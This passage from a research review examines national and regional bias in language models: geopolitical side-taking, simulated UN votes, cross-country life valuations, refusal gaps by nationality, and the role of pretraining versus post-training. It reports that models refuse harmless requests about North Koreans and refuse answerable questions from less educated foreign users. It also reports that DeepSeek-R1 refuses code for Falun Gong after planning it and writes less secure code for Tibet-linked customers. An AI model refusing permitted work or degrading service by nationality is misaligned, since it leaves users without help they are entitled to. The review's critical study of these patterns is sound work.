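GigaChat is a Russian model but usually preferred the American account, so the developer's home country again does not predict which side a model favors. Correct labels made GigaChat far more cautious, and it called both accounts equally correct 62% of the time. If labels have this effect more widely, tests that state a nationality may underestimate how strongly a model favors one side when the nationality is only implied.

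Salnikov and colleagues see an explicit bias towards the United States, but a model may choose an account because it is more accurate or better written. Language models drafted some of the accounts, and the researchers reviewed and edited them. The researchers swapped the labels to separate the effect of the country from that of the content. But an account that presents American policy from an American point of view is plainly mislabelled when it is labelled as Chinese, so a model has good reason to reject both accounts after the swap.

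Asking for an unbiased answer had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini, which chose the American account 83% of the time with the instruction and 81% without it. Telling the models to answer as a "Chinese patriot" had a much larger effect, and all four then chose the unlabelled Chinese account at least 93% of the time. This shows that the models follow instructions about perspective, but it is little evidence of the view they hold by default.

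Salnikov and colleagues report that the language of the prompt made only a marginal difference, but their figures don't clearly support this. In disputes between the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American account for 79% of events in English and 57% in Chinese, while Qwen chose it for 29% in English and 50% in Chinese. Each change amounts to three events out of only 14, a sample too small to show whether language had an effect.

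### Blame and foreign policy

Unlike historical disputes, recorded votes have a definite answer. Choi and colleagues had four models vote as each permanent member of the UN Security Council on 66 failed draft resolutions. A simulated vote in favour scored 1 if the country had voted against, a simulated vote against scored −1 if the country had voted in favour, and errors involving an abstention counted half. A positive total means that the model overstated the country's support.

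All four models erred in this direction for the Western members, with totals of 16 to 24.5 for the United States, 13 to 21 for the United Kingdom and 13.5 to 19 for France. Three models scored between 4 and 9 for China, but GPT-4o-mini scored −30 for both China and Russia. Part of the Western totals may reflect a general tendency to vote yes, since three models also scored above zero for China, but that tendency alone would not explain why the Western totals were higher.

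How a model portrays a country in one task may not predict how it portrays that country in another. GPT-4o-mini's simulated votes made the United States look unusually cooperative, but in the test with invented vetoes it named the United States about 60% of the time and Russia 37%. The other three models mostly named Russia.

Well-known conflicts also seem to produce more uneven judgments. Abboud and colleagues used paired legal scenarios to measure how unequal the two answers were, though their scores don't show which country got more blame. Inequality was highest for China and Taiwan (5.33 out of 15) and for Russia and Ukraine (5.24), and lowest for Ethiopia and Eritrea (2.89). Compared with invented or peaceful pairs, inequality increased most in loaded wording, followed by who bears responsibility and how serious the harm is, each by about a quarter to a third of a point on a scale from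 0 to 3.

Advice to governments can depend on the country too. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested models on 400 invented diplomatic and security scenarios. The models often recommended less escalation and less intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and the United Kingdom. This difference does not clearly favour either side. Recommending restraint to Russia might reflect a judgment that Russian force is less legitimate, or recommending force to the United States might reflect how often American governments have used it. Without a standard for the right decision in each scenario, the results cannot show which advice is biased.

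### Trading lives in one country against lives in another

Some findings go against the usual pattern of favouring rich Western countries. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives in two countries, and used the choices to estimate exchange rates between lives in different countries, as Trhlik and colleagues later did. GPT-4o valued American lives less than Chinese lives, and Chinese lives less than Pakistani lives.

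*Randomness, Not Representation* retested this result by adding a neutral option. GPT-4o then chose "no preference" for every pair of countries, which suggests that the forced choice had created the hierarchy.

The objection is strong, but it does not fully refute the finding. Post-training may have taught GPT-4o to answer that all lives are equal, but that answer would not help a system that has to divide a limited supply of medicine. A model that only broke ties would switch as soon as the other option saved more people, so tie-breaking cannot explain a very unequal exchange rate.

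These preferences can also shift with the wording of the prompt, and Qwen's shifted far more than Claude's in the experiment by Trhlik and colleagues. Even a stable exchange rate may not measure how much a model values people. A model could choose to save lives in Pakistan because it judges the need to be greater there, based on training text suggesting that fewer others will help. Researchers could test this by stating in the prompt that both groups would otherwise receive the same help. If the preference disappeared, it would have come from an assumption about how much help each group would get, whereas a preference that remained would more likely come from valuing the lives themselves unequally.

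## Refusals and quality of service by region

A model can also treat regions differently by declining to answer. Many audits discard refusals, and the bias score for region ratings even improves when a model refuses. Whether a refusal harms the people of a region depends on what the model refused to do.

| What the model refuses | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A user from the region | A man from a Russian village asks a school science question | He gets less help than other users |
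| A harmless request about the region | Someone asks about renting a room to a North Korean | Nobody gets help with that subject |
| Abuse of the region's people | Someone asks for a blog post saying that Pakistanis don't deserve health care | The refusal protects Pakistanis |

A high refusal rate is good for abusive requests but bad for harmless ones. If an auditor combined both kinds of request into one figure per country, a model that refused to insult Mexicans would look the same as one that refused to help them.

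### Harmless requests about North Koreans

In a test of everyday situations by Kashif and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. A second set of prompts asked what to do in practical settings, such as housing assistance or assigning tasks at work. Llama refused 58 of 60 of these prompts for North Koreans and 33 of 60 for Americans. Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none of the prompts in either set.

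The gap between the two nationalities rose slightly, from 38 to 42 percentage points, while the ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.76. With 33 American refusals, the ratio could not have exceeded 60 ÷ 33, or 1.82, so its fall does not show that the disparity shrank. Half of the second set was worded in terms of declining to help the person, and the published counts combine both wordings, so some of these refusals may have protected the person rather than withheld service.

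Sanctions on North Korea could explain part of the gap, but results from another Llama model suggest a broader cause. In Kamruzzaman and colleagues' test of national personas and emotions, Llama 3.2 3B refused 27.1% of the requests for North Korea, 14.8% for Saudi Arabia and 9.4% each for Iraq and Afghanistan. The average for Latin America and the Caribbean was 3.3%. Saudi Arabia faces no sanctions comparable to North Korea's. The situations that Llama refused for a North Korean included getting into a crowded bus and a father coming home after a long illness. Certain country names seem to have made Llama more likely to refuse, whatever the request. The pattern is less clear further down the list, since Switzerland and Germany were also among the ten countries with the most refusals, at just over 5%.

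The other three models in that study almost never refused. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found similar variation between models for social groups. When models played a Black person, some never refused a harmless task and others refused 40% of the time. A refusal gap in one model is therefore poor evidence about other models.

### Why scoring single answers misses the gap

Kashif and colleagues also tested whether common tools for measuring bias would detect the disparity in Llama's refusals. They used two word lists, a classifier trained on toxic comments, and four language models used as judges. Auditors often remove refusals before applying such tools. When Kashif and colleagues restored all 154 confirmed refusals, none of the seven tools detected the disparity.

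Each tool scores one response at a time, and the auditor then averages the scores for each nationality. If *r* is the share of prompts the model refuses, the result is

average = *r* × (average score of a refusal) + (1 − *r*) × (average score of an answer)

A polite refusal contains nothing offensive, so it usually scores close to zero for bias, and more refusals lower the average. Suppose that a judge flags 30% of the answers about either nationality as biased and flags no refusals. In the first set, Llama gave 17 answers about North Koreans and 40 about Americans. The judge would therefore flag answers to 8.5% of the prompts about North Koreans and 20% of those about Americans. North Koreans would seem to face less than half as much bias as Americans, only because Llama refused prompts about them more often.

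The real scores shifted in the same direction. In the first set, a judge based on Llama flagged answers about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans, and including the refusals lowered the ratio to 2.03. Across both sets, it flagged 17 of the 154 refusals. In 10 of these it gave the refusal itself as the harm, but it applied the same reasoning to refusals about Americans. A single refusal contains no information about how often the model refuses other groups, so a more accurate judge would not solve the problem, and an auditor has to compare refusal rates directly.

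One of the word lists, HurtLex, appeared to detect the gap only because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and HurtLex lists "can" as a hurtful word. Including the refusals raised its ratio of North Korean to American scores in the first set from 0.79 to 1.18, but without the entry for "can", the ratio was 0.77.

Small text-matching errors can also distort refusal counts. Llama sometimes wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, but the original filter recognised only the straight one and missed 20 refusals about North Koreans in the second set. This error would have reduced the ratio from 1.76 to 1.15, hiding most of the disparity.

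### Uneven protection from abuse

Models also differ in which groups they protect from harmful requests. For *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as one for a dialogue in which an interviewer denies job offers to a group. They filled the templates with 21 nationalities, three from each of seven parts of the world, and with groups defined by religion, gender and sexual orientation. They gave the requests to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

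Mexicans were among the three most protected nationalities in every model. GPT-4o also refused especially often for Chinese people and Iranians, Llama for Ethiopians and Congolese people, and Gemini for Ethiopians, Turks and Indians. Americans, Canadians and the French were consistently among the least protected.

People from rich Western countries are thus at a disadvantage here, unlike in most audits of ratings. The argument that abuse does more harm to people who already face discrimination is a good reason to refuse to write abuse of Mexicans, but it doesn't justify writing abuse of Canadians, which helps nobody with a legitimate purpose. Khorramrouz and Levy argue that models should judge a request by its content and intent rather than by the group it names.

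Their refusal rates are more reliable than their compliance rates. They sorted responses into refusals, full compliance, and partial refusals, in which the model writes the text but adds a disclaimer. When checked against human labels, their method scored 98% at recognising refusals but only about 54% and 56% on the other two categories. They also did not measure how severe the abuse was, so a model might comply equally often for two nationalities but write much worse things about one of them.

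A model that reacts to the name of a group may refuse harmless requests as well as abusive ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 open models and found that they often refused harmless prompts mentioning prominent racial and religious groups, yet failed to block attacks on disabled people. It is unclear whether the nationalities that models protect most from abuse are also those for which they most often refuse ordinary requests, because neither study measured both for the same nationalities.

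### Users from different countries

The evidence so far concerns subject regions. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) varied the user region instead. They put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions and gave the questions to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all since superseded. In the best-controlled test, the biographies were worded very similarly, listed the same hobbies, and differed only in country and education. The table shows the share of questions Claude answered correctly.

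| User | Science questions | Questions about common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| No biography | 95.6% | 78.2% |
| Highly educated American | 94.1% | 76.5% |
| Highly educated Iranian | 94.8% | 77.4% |
| Less educated American | 91.7% | 74.1% |
| Less educated Iranian | 69.3% | 66.2% |

The less educated Iranian user got far worse answers than the less educated American user, while nationality made almost no difference for highly educated users. An audit that tested only highly educated users would have missed this gap. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this test.

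A further test included users from China and used biographies that varied more between countries. On science questions from less educated users, Claude answered correctly about 92% of the time for Americans, 84% for Chinese users and 80% for Iranians. For highly educated users, it did slightly worse for Iranians, while its answers for Chinese users were at least as accurate as those without a biography.

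Across all the tests, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.0% for less educated Americans, 3.8% for highly educated foreigners and 3.6% when it was given no user biography. GPT-4 and Llama each refused less than 2% of questions from every type of foreign or American user. One question asked which bombs release much more of their energy as heat than conventional ones. Without a biography, Claude answered "nuclear", but it told a less educated Russian user that it was not comfortable discussing explosives. Refusals were not counted as correct answers, so they account for some of the lost accuracy.

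The biographies were caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and several foreign ones were in broken English. The prompt also did not say that the biography described the user. Some of Claude's replies were in the voice of the person described, such as "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters", so Claude may have been imitating that person rather than answering them. The imitation would still rest on a stereotype, but clearly labelling the biography as a user profile might prevent it.

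A model can also serve people badly while answering every question. *HealMed* (2026) tested models in nine languages on medical questions that doctors and other medical experts had checked. GPT-4o refused 2.0% of open-ended questions in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, but none in English. The newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash refused none in any of the three languages. But on questions with a fixed answer, the average accuracy of 14 models was 15.4 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English and 28.9 points lower in Zulu.

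The shortfall was much smaller in the best models. The five commercial models averaged 1.9 to 5.5 points lower accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six languages. Language is an imperfect stand-in for region, since many people in South Africa or Kenya would write to a model in English. Even so, comparing only refusal rates would have missed almost all of the difference.

### Political figures by country and language

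Refusals to discuss politicians depend on both the politician's country and the language of the question. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models, in the six official languages of the United Nations, to describe 2,371 political figures. The models refused in 3.3% of 156,486 responses.

The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused questions about people born in China more often than questions about others. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and had very high refusal rates when the question was in Russian. Gemini with its default safety filters refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Some language effects were not linked to the developer's home country. Claude and GPT-4o refused most often in Chinese, while Mistral,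 Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic.

The form of a refusal is some evidence of its source. Noels and colleagues distinguish error messages, canned replies that recur word for word across different questions, and replies in the model's own words. They assume that errors and canned replies come from separate filters and refusals in the model's own words come from its post-training. DeepSeek and Gemini sometimes returned errors, while GigaChat and YandexGPT often gave canned replies.

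Some of these refusals had causes other than censorship. Gemini's answer to a question about Michael Collins was that two prominent people have that name, and the model grading the answers counted this as a refusal. Other refusals were answers that the model had no information about the person. A model may have less information about politicians from a country with little training text, so an accurate answer of this kind could look like a policy about that country.

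A model that rarely refuses can still answer selectively. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, another Chinese model, seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out facts about them that at least 80% of the models mentioned. The evidence that these omissions were deliberate is weak, because Wenxiaoyan gave shorter answers and only nine Chinese figures had facts about crimes that were this widely mentioned.

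### A finding of no difference

In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, which complied most often with requests about the United States and France and refused most often for China and Russia. According to a note in the paper, these differences were statistically significant. The paper nevertheless concluded that "refusal distributions do not differ across countries", which seems to contradict the other studies.

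The conclusion apparently refers to the models' consistency. A model that often refused requests about one country also often refused them about others, as in this invented example.

| Invented example | Refusals about the United States | Refusals about China |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 20% |
| Model 2 | 30% | 60% |

Model 2 refuses three times as often as Model 1 for both countries, but each model refuses twice as often about China as about the other country. Only the second comparison, within each model, shows whether a model treats the countries equally.

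Refusal rates differed widely between models in the real data. Llama 3.1 8B refused 63% of the full set of prompts and Mixtral refused 20%, which can make the effect of a country look minor. Averaging across models can also hide differences between countries. If Chinese models refuse more prompts about Chinese politicians and Gemini refuses more about American ones, those differences will partly cancel out.

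The prompts were also less closely matched than in a counterfactual pair. Yadav and colleagues started with prompts on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as Tibetan independence and Taiwan's sovereignty, and had a language model write versions for other countries. The French version of a prompt about Tibet may concern a much milder dispute, so the higher refusal rate for China could reflect the subject rather than the country. Liu and colleagues used almost identical versions and still found a gap in Chinese-developed models.

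### Less secure code for customers in Tibet

Mentioning a region may also affect the quality of a model's technical work. The American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It gave the model 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant phrases about the customer, such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by Uyghurs". It tested 121 combinations of phrases, with five attempts at each task. Another language model then judged whether the code was secure.

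When the prompt had no added phrase, 19% of the programs had serious vulnerabilities. When the prompt said the program was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, although CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%.

The figure for Tibet is uncertain. Each combination produced 250 programs, so the 8.2-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points. That would barely rule out chance in a single planned comparison, and CrowdStrike highlighted this result from among 121. CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, but does not give the size of each effect. The general finding is plausible, but it would be much stronger if replicated with a few combinations chosen in advance.

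The evidence of refusals is more convincing. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, it planned the program in detail in its written reasoning and then refused, so it was able to do the task. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable model without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself.

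### Law, policy and training as explanations

The main explanations for these differences make distinct predictions, but they overlap. A law may lead a company to adopt a policy, which it carries out through post-training or a filter. Associations from pretraining may then influence which requests the model treats as sensitive.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Law | Companies under the same law restrict the same subjects |
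| Developer policy | Companies under the same law behave differently, or refusals change when a company changes its filter |
| Post-training | The assistant refuses where its base model answers |
| Pretraining associations | Models from different companies share a pattern, particularly in one language |

Post-training is the most likely cause of Llama's refusals about North Koreans. Gemma and Mistral also learned from large amounts of web text but refused none of the same prompts. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found that refusal tendencies are stable across sizes and generations within a model family, which also suggests they depend on the developer's choices. Pretraining may still explain why North Korea was affected more than the United States, if Llama had learned to associate North Korea with weapons and sanctions and post-training taught the model to avoid such subjects. Testing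 Llama's base model would not easily settle this, because base models often fail to answer questions for other reasons.

Uneven protection from abuse probably has a similar cause. Developers who train a model to refuse hateful requests may use more examples about groups that are frequent targets of hate, and the model may not fully learn to refuse similar requests about Canadians. Khorramrouz and Levy did not have access to the training data, so this remains a guess.

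Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two causes for Claude's behaviour. The training text may contain prejudice against people who speak English as a second language, and human feedback may have taught the model to avoid answers that could mislead a less knowledgeable user, which would explain why Claude refused questions it could answer for others. Neither cause explains why GPT-4 did so much better, unless the companies' post-training differed.

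Law is a more likely explanation for the Chinese models' refusals. DeepSeek's refusals fit China's content rules, which also cover threats to national unity. But Wenxiaoyan is subject to the same rules and seldom refused to discuss Chinese politicians, so the law does not determine how a company complies. Gemini's refusals about American politicians more likely reflect Google's own policy. Gemini's filters clearly contributed, because many of the refusals were error messages. The version with the filters turned off refused less often, but it was also a different Gemini model, so the comparison does not isolate the filters' effect.

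The insecure code is harder to explain. CrowdStrike suggests that political post-training taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative qualities, with the side effect of worsening unrelated work, and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write worse code for Tibetans. Negative associations in the pretraining text could also produce this side effect. Comparing the model before and after the political training would show whether the problem came from that training or from pretraining, but would require DeepSeek's cooperation.

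Western models provide the clearest sign that pretraining can contribute, because their developers have no obvious reason to enforce Chinese censorship. Noels and colleagues cite 2024 research by Ahmed and Knockel, who found that such models avoided topics prohibited in China when asked in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, but not when asked in Traditional Chinese, which is standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Censorship of mainland websites removes these topics from much of the available text in Simplified Chinese, so a model can learn to avoid them even if nobody trains it to refuse.

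## Tracing the differences to pretraining

Chinese censorship shows how a regional difference could begin in pretraining, but it is hard to prove that a particular difference began there. A pattern that appears in both the training text and the model's answers is weak evidence, because post-training or real differences between countries could produce the same answers. Researchers can learn more by comparing a model before and after post-training. The best evidence comes from experiments that change the training text and measure the effect on the model's answers.

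### Where the training text comes from

Open collections of pretraining text are mostly in English. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that English made up 96% of documents in the Pile and 97% in RedPajama. It also found that most of the web pages it checked, 100,000 from each of five collections, were stored on servers in the United States. Server location is only a rough guide to where a page comes from, since a Kenyan newspaper may rent space on an American server.

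National web addresses are misleading too. *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (2020) points out that they exaggerate Estonia's share of the web, because nearly all Estonian sites use the national ending, and understate that of the United States, where most sites do not. *AboutMe* (2024) instead used websites' descriptions of themselves, which identified a country for 63% of sites, compared with 10% for national web addresses. The most common countries were the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Canada and Australia.

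The language of a text also affects which country it is about. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found that English image captions over-represent the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, while Japanese captions mention Japan most. But such counts can be misleading. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) found that Iceland was the most common country in one collection of captions, possibly because of repeated content. These collections are used to train image models, but language and country are probably linked in ordinary web text too.

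State media produce a large part of the available text in some languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) searched FineWeb, an open collection of web text, for pages from state media, which it defines broadly enough to include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. State media produced 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. More than half of the state media pages came from outlets under government editorial control.

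State media made up less than 1% of English pages throughout, but controlled outlets' share of those state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Most of the recent rise seems to come from independent broadcasters blocking the programs that collect web text. These figures apply each outlet's 2025 classification to every year. With the 2022 classification, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

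### Whether scarce text predicts errors

If a lack of text causes errors, models should make more errors about countries that people write less about. An early benchmark, WorldBench (2024), tested models on public economic statistics for different countries. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that error rates on WorldBench were much higher for poorer countries. TiEBe (2025) tested models on notable events, and they answered more accurately about events in the United States than about those in France or Brazil.

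Tests of practical geography mostly show a similar gap between regions. In *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025), models did up to 50% worse at reconstructing travel routes in the Global South than in the Global North. GPT-4.1 was an exception because it did unusually well in South Asia, mostly on hiking trails in Bhutan. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more errors about Cairo, Kabul and Sucre than about large, rich cities such as New York.

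Two results do not fit a simple link between how much training text a region has and how well models know it. In *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts, all model families and sizes did worst on African and Asian topics. Performance on South American topics was among the best, even though less than 0.2% of the material in text, speech and video datasets comes from South America, according to an audit cited in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*. In *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025), Llama 3 70B did best on questions about time and place that involved African countries, and significantly worse on those about North America. The questions about African countries may be easier because most of these countries have a single time zone and no daylight saving time, and this could matter more than the amount of text.

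Few studies both count a region's mentions in training text and measure models' performance for that region. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) counted the names of ten large cities per region in a billion tokens of training text. In regions whose cities were named more often, models' performance tended to scale more regularly with their general ability (Spearman correlation of 0.8). This suggests that progress is less predictable for regions with little text, but it doesn't show that models make more errors there. Wealth could also explain much of the link, because rich countries produce both more text and better statistics.

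### Agreement between models

A shared source of text would explain why models from different companies and countries often rank places alike, as six American and Chinese models did when they rated people from China's provinces. But the similar post-training methods that developers use could also explain this, and some answers are alike because they are true. Measured facts about capability cannot explain why the models agree on which provinces have capable people, but the models may all be inferring capability from regional wealth.

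Disagreement between models is also hard to interpret. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects the training text, the languages a model supports and the rules for moderating its answers. Outsiders usually see only the combined effect. Successive GPT models also default to different countries, which Janowicz and colleagues take as a sign that the training text is not the whole explanation.

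### How stereotypes emerge during pretraining

A few developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used more than 780 checkpoints, mainly from the open model families OLMo 2 and Pythia, to find out when stereotypes appear. They gave the models pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, after adjusting for length.

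In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the overall score rose most sharply during the first 7% of pretraining, then stayed fairly stable through post-training. For the 216 pairs about nationality, the score rose from 38% before training to 49% after 10,000 steps. An untrained model has not learned any associations with nations, so the 38% must come from the words in the sentences, and 50% is not a neutral point on this test. The rise is therefore better evidence of learned associations than the score.

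Yahia and colleagues then checked whether the stereotypes matched the training text. For each pair, they compared how strongly the group's name was associated with the two contrasting words:

log₂[P(Italy and lazy) ÷ (P(Italy) × P(lazy))] − log₂[P(Italy and diligent) ÷ (P(Italy) × P(diligent))]

Two words count as occurring together if they are within 40 words of each other. Each term in the difference is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio used in the earlier example of countries and danger. If "lazy" appeared near "Italy" twice as often as chance would predict and "diligent" half as often, the difference would be 1 − (−1) = 2.

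The larger this difference, the more the model tended to favour the stereotyped sentence, even after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. The relationship was absent before training but statistically significant from step 2,000 onwards, in both model families and on both sets of sentences. It is a correlation, but it appeared too early for post-training to be the original cause.

They also examined the internal activations of models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, before and after post-training. They scrambled the model's input for a group's name, which weakened the stereotype, and then restored the activation at one position to see how much of the stereotype returned. In the post-trained model, activations copied from the base model restored the stereotype about as well as the model's own, and copying in the other direction gave a similar result. Post-training had apparently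 left the underlying association in place. The test covered gender, race and profession, but not nationality.

### What post-training changes

Other comparisons also suggest that post-training weakens regional associations without reversing them. Elbouanani and colleagues found a smaller average bias in post-trained models than in base models (0.346 against 0.432), but both favoured the same countries, politicians and companies. The paper gives the same two figures for a different quantity, the variation between languages, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that post-training raised the level of expertise in models' answers but hardly changed the ranking of demographic groups.

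*Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) reports a larger improvement. Post-trained Llama models showed much less country bias than base models when recommending jobs to people from different countries. But the base models produced only about a tenth as many recommendations. With so few recommendations, two countries can seem to get different jobs by chance, so some of the improvement may not be real.

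Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reach the opposite conclusion about geopolitical preferences, which they think originate in post-training. They compared base and post-trained versions of seven small models on scenarios involving two countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace. The model had to say which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' order and roles, and measured each preference as

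log-odds = ln(probability of choosing China ÷ probability of choosing the other country)

A value of 0 is neutral, and 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of China. The table shows the four Chinese models' results in English.

| Model | Developer | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu AI | −1.47 | −0.10 |
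| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen went from almost neutral to choosing China about 95% of the time, and was the only model that ended up clearly favouring China. The three Western models moved against China. Six of the seven models moved in the direction expected from their developer's home country, but with only seven models this could easily happen by chance.

The size of the preference also depended on the format. When Qwen could first explain its reasoning in a sentence or two, its log-odds fell from 2.91 to 0.84, and its final choices were split almost evenly. GLM, a Chinese model that had seemed neutral, went from −0.10 to −2.47, a strong preference against China.

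Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model may have preferences that a multiple-choice question does not reveal. The base version of Mistral gave almost no probability to either permitted answer, so its result means little. The base models in Elbouanani and colleagues' study favoured some countries over others, so base models in general are unlikely to be neutral.

The findings are compatible if pretraining creates the associations and post-training largely determines how a model uses them. A base model could associate China with both economic growth and repression, and post-training could change which association affects its judgment of a border dispute. Post-training can also strengthen one regional bias while weakening another, as Mor-Lan and colleagues found with American defaults and countries that share a language.

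### Training on state media

To show directly that text can change how a model portrays a country, researchers have to add the text themselves. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) took Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on very little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents from one of three sources.

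| Source | How it was matched to the scripted news | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| News articles scripted by the Chinese government | – | Tests the effect of government wording |
| Other news from state-controlled media | Topic, year and length | Controls for the events covered |
| General Chinese web text | Length | Controls for the language |

Every version then received the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 prompts about China's leaders, institutions and political system with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the post-training, and judged which was more favourable. If the extra text had no effect, each version should have given the more favourable answer about half of the time.

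After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time. All three sources made the answers more favourable, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. The scripted news had the largest effect, larger even than that of other state-controlled news on similar events. The effect also appeared in other languages, particularly Traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with Simplified Chinese.

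The 80% measures how often the answers changed, not how much, but some changed completely. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and described China as a democratic country, while the version trained on the same amount of general web text still answered yes.

This experiment is the strongest evidence that pretraining text can cause such a difference, but it probably exaggerates the effect the same articles would have in ordinary training. The model was trained on them last, and models tend to retain recent text better. Commercial developers also mix such articles with far more text of other kinds. Waight and colleagues found a similar effect with Llama 3.1, though they say they do not know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

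The text is available to commercial developers. In CulturaX, an open collection of web text, 1.64% of the Chinese documents shared long passages with scripted news or with articles from an app that promotes official ideology, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic could complete between 3% and 10% of phrases typical of this material, so it was probably in their training data.

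These models' answers fit the same explanation. Human judges found GPT-3.5's answers about China more favourable in Chinese than in English 75% of the time, compared with 53% for questions about other subjects. Across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their language, the less free a country's press was, the more favourable models were to its government when answering in the local language. This last result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways.

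Pretraining text does not fully explain how models portray China. DeepSeek-R1 gave more favourable answers than GPT-4o to 99% of the prompts, in both English and Chinese. China's content rules could influence any stage of development, and *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* investigates their effects.

Waight and colleagues also measured how models describe a government, which may not affect how they treat its citizens. A model that learned to praise China's leaders might still reject a Chinese applicant for a loan. Researchers could test this by asking the same versions of Llama to choose between people who differ only in nationality.

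### Correcting the training text

A correction removes an association if the model no longer shows it even in tasks the correction did not cover. If the association comes back when the task or wording changes, the correction has only concealed it. Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective corrections have to take place in pretraining because associations form so early.

Their own results show how difficult that may be. They compared 25 models trained on different mixtures of text. On one set of stereotypes, models trained on either of two collections alone scored 61.0% and 61.9%, while training on a mixture with three quarters from the second gave 63.5%, more biased than either. Keeping only the documents that a quality filter rated highest raised bias by 3.7 percentage points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 for another. However, none of these mixtures was designed to balance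 regions, so the results show only that ordinary changes in the data have unpredictable effects.

Removing state media would also be hard. Only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from a known government or news website, so blocking those sites would leave most of the copied text in place. Developers could instead add text about neglected countries, but they would struggle to check the results for many of those countries. *AtlasNLP* (2026) looked for datasets used in language research that state which country they represent, and found ten or fewer for 121 of 197 countries.

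Removing every difference between countries would be a mistake. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), one model played 63 people from China, Slovakia and the United States and answered 7 on a ten-point survey question for nearly all of them. That was close to the real averages for Slovakia (6.4) and the United States (6.7) but far from China's (2.8). The study also fine-tuned models on the personas with the worst results and checked for side effects on the others. Any correction aimed at a few countries needs this kind of check.

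### Correcting the finished model

The simplest correction is an instruction in the prompt. Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer "as neutrally as possible regardless of countries involved". When Qwen had to say who acted more justifiably, the odds of it favoring China fell from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1. Across both questions, a little over half of the preference remained, measured in log-odds. The instruction did not change the model's parameters, so the suppressed part of the preference would return whenever a user left the instruction out.

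Another approach is to hide the nationality. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) replaced stated nationalities with names typical of them, and GPT-4o's bias score on questions without enough information to answer fell from 0.035 to 0.006. The replacement does not change how the model treats a nationality when it is stated. Hiding nationality may still be useful to an employer whose software can delete it from an application before a model reads it, but names, schools and addresses can reveal much the same information.

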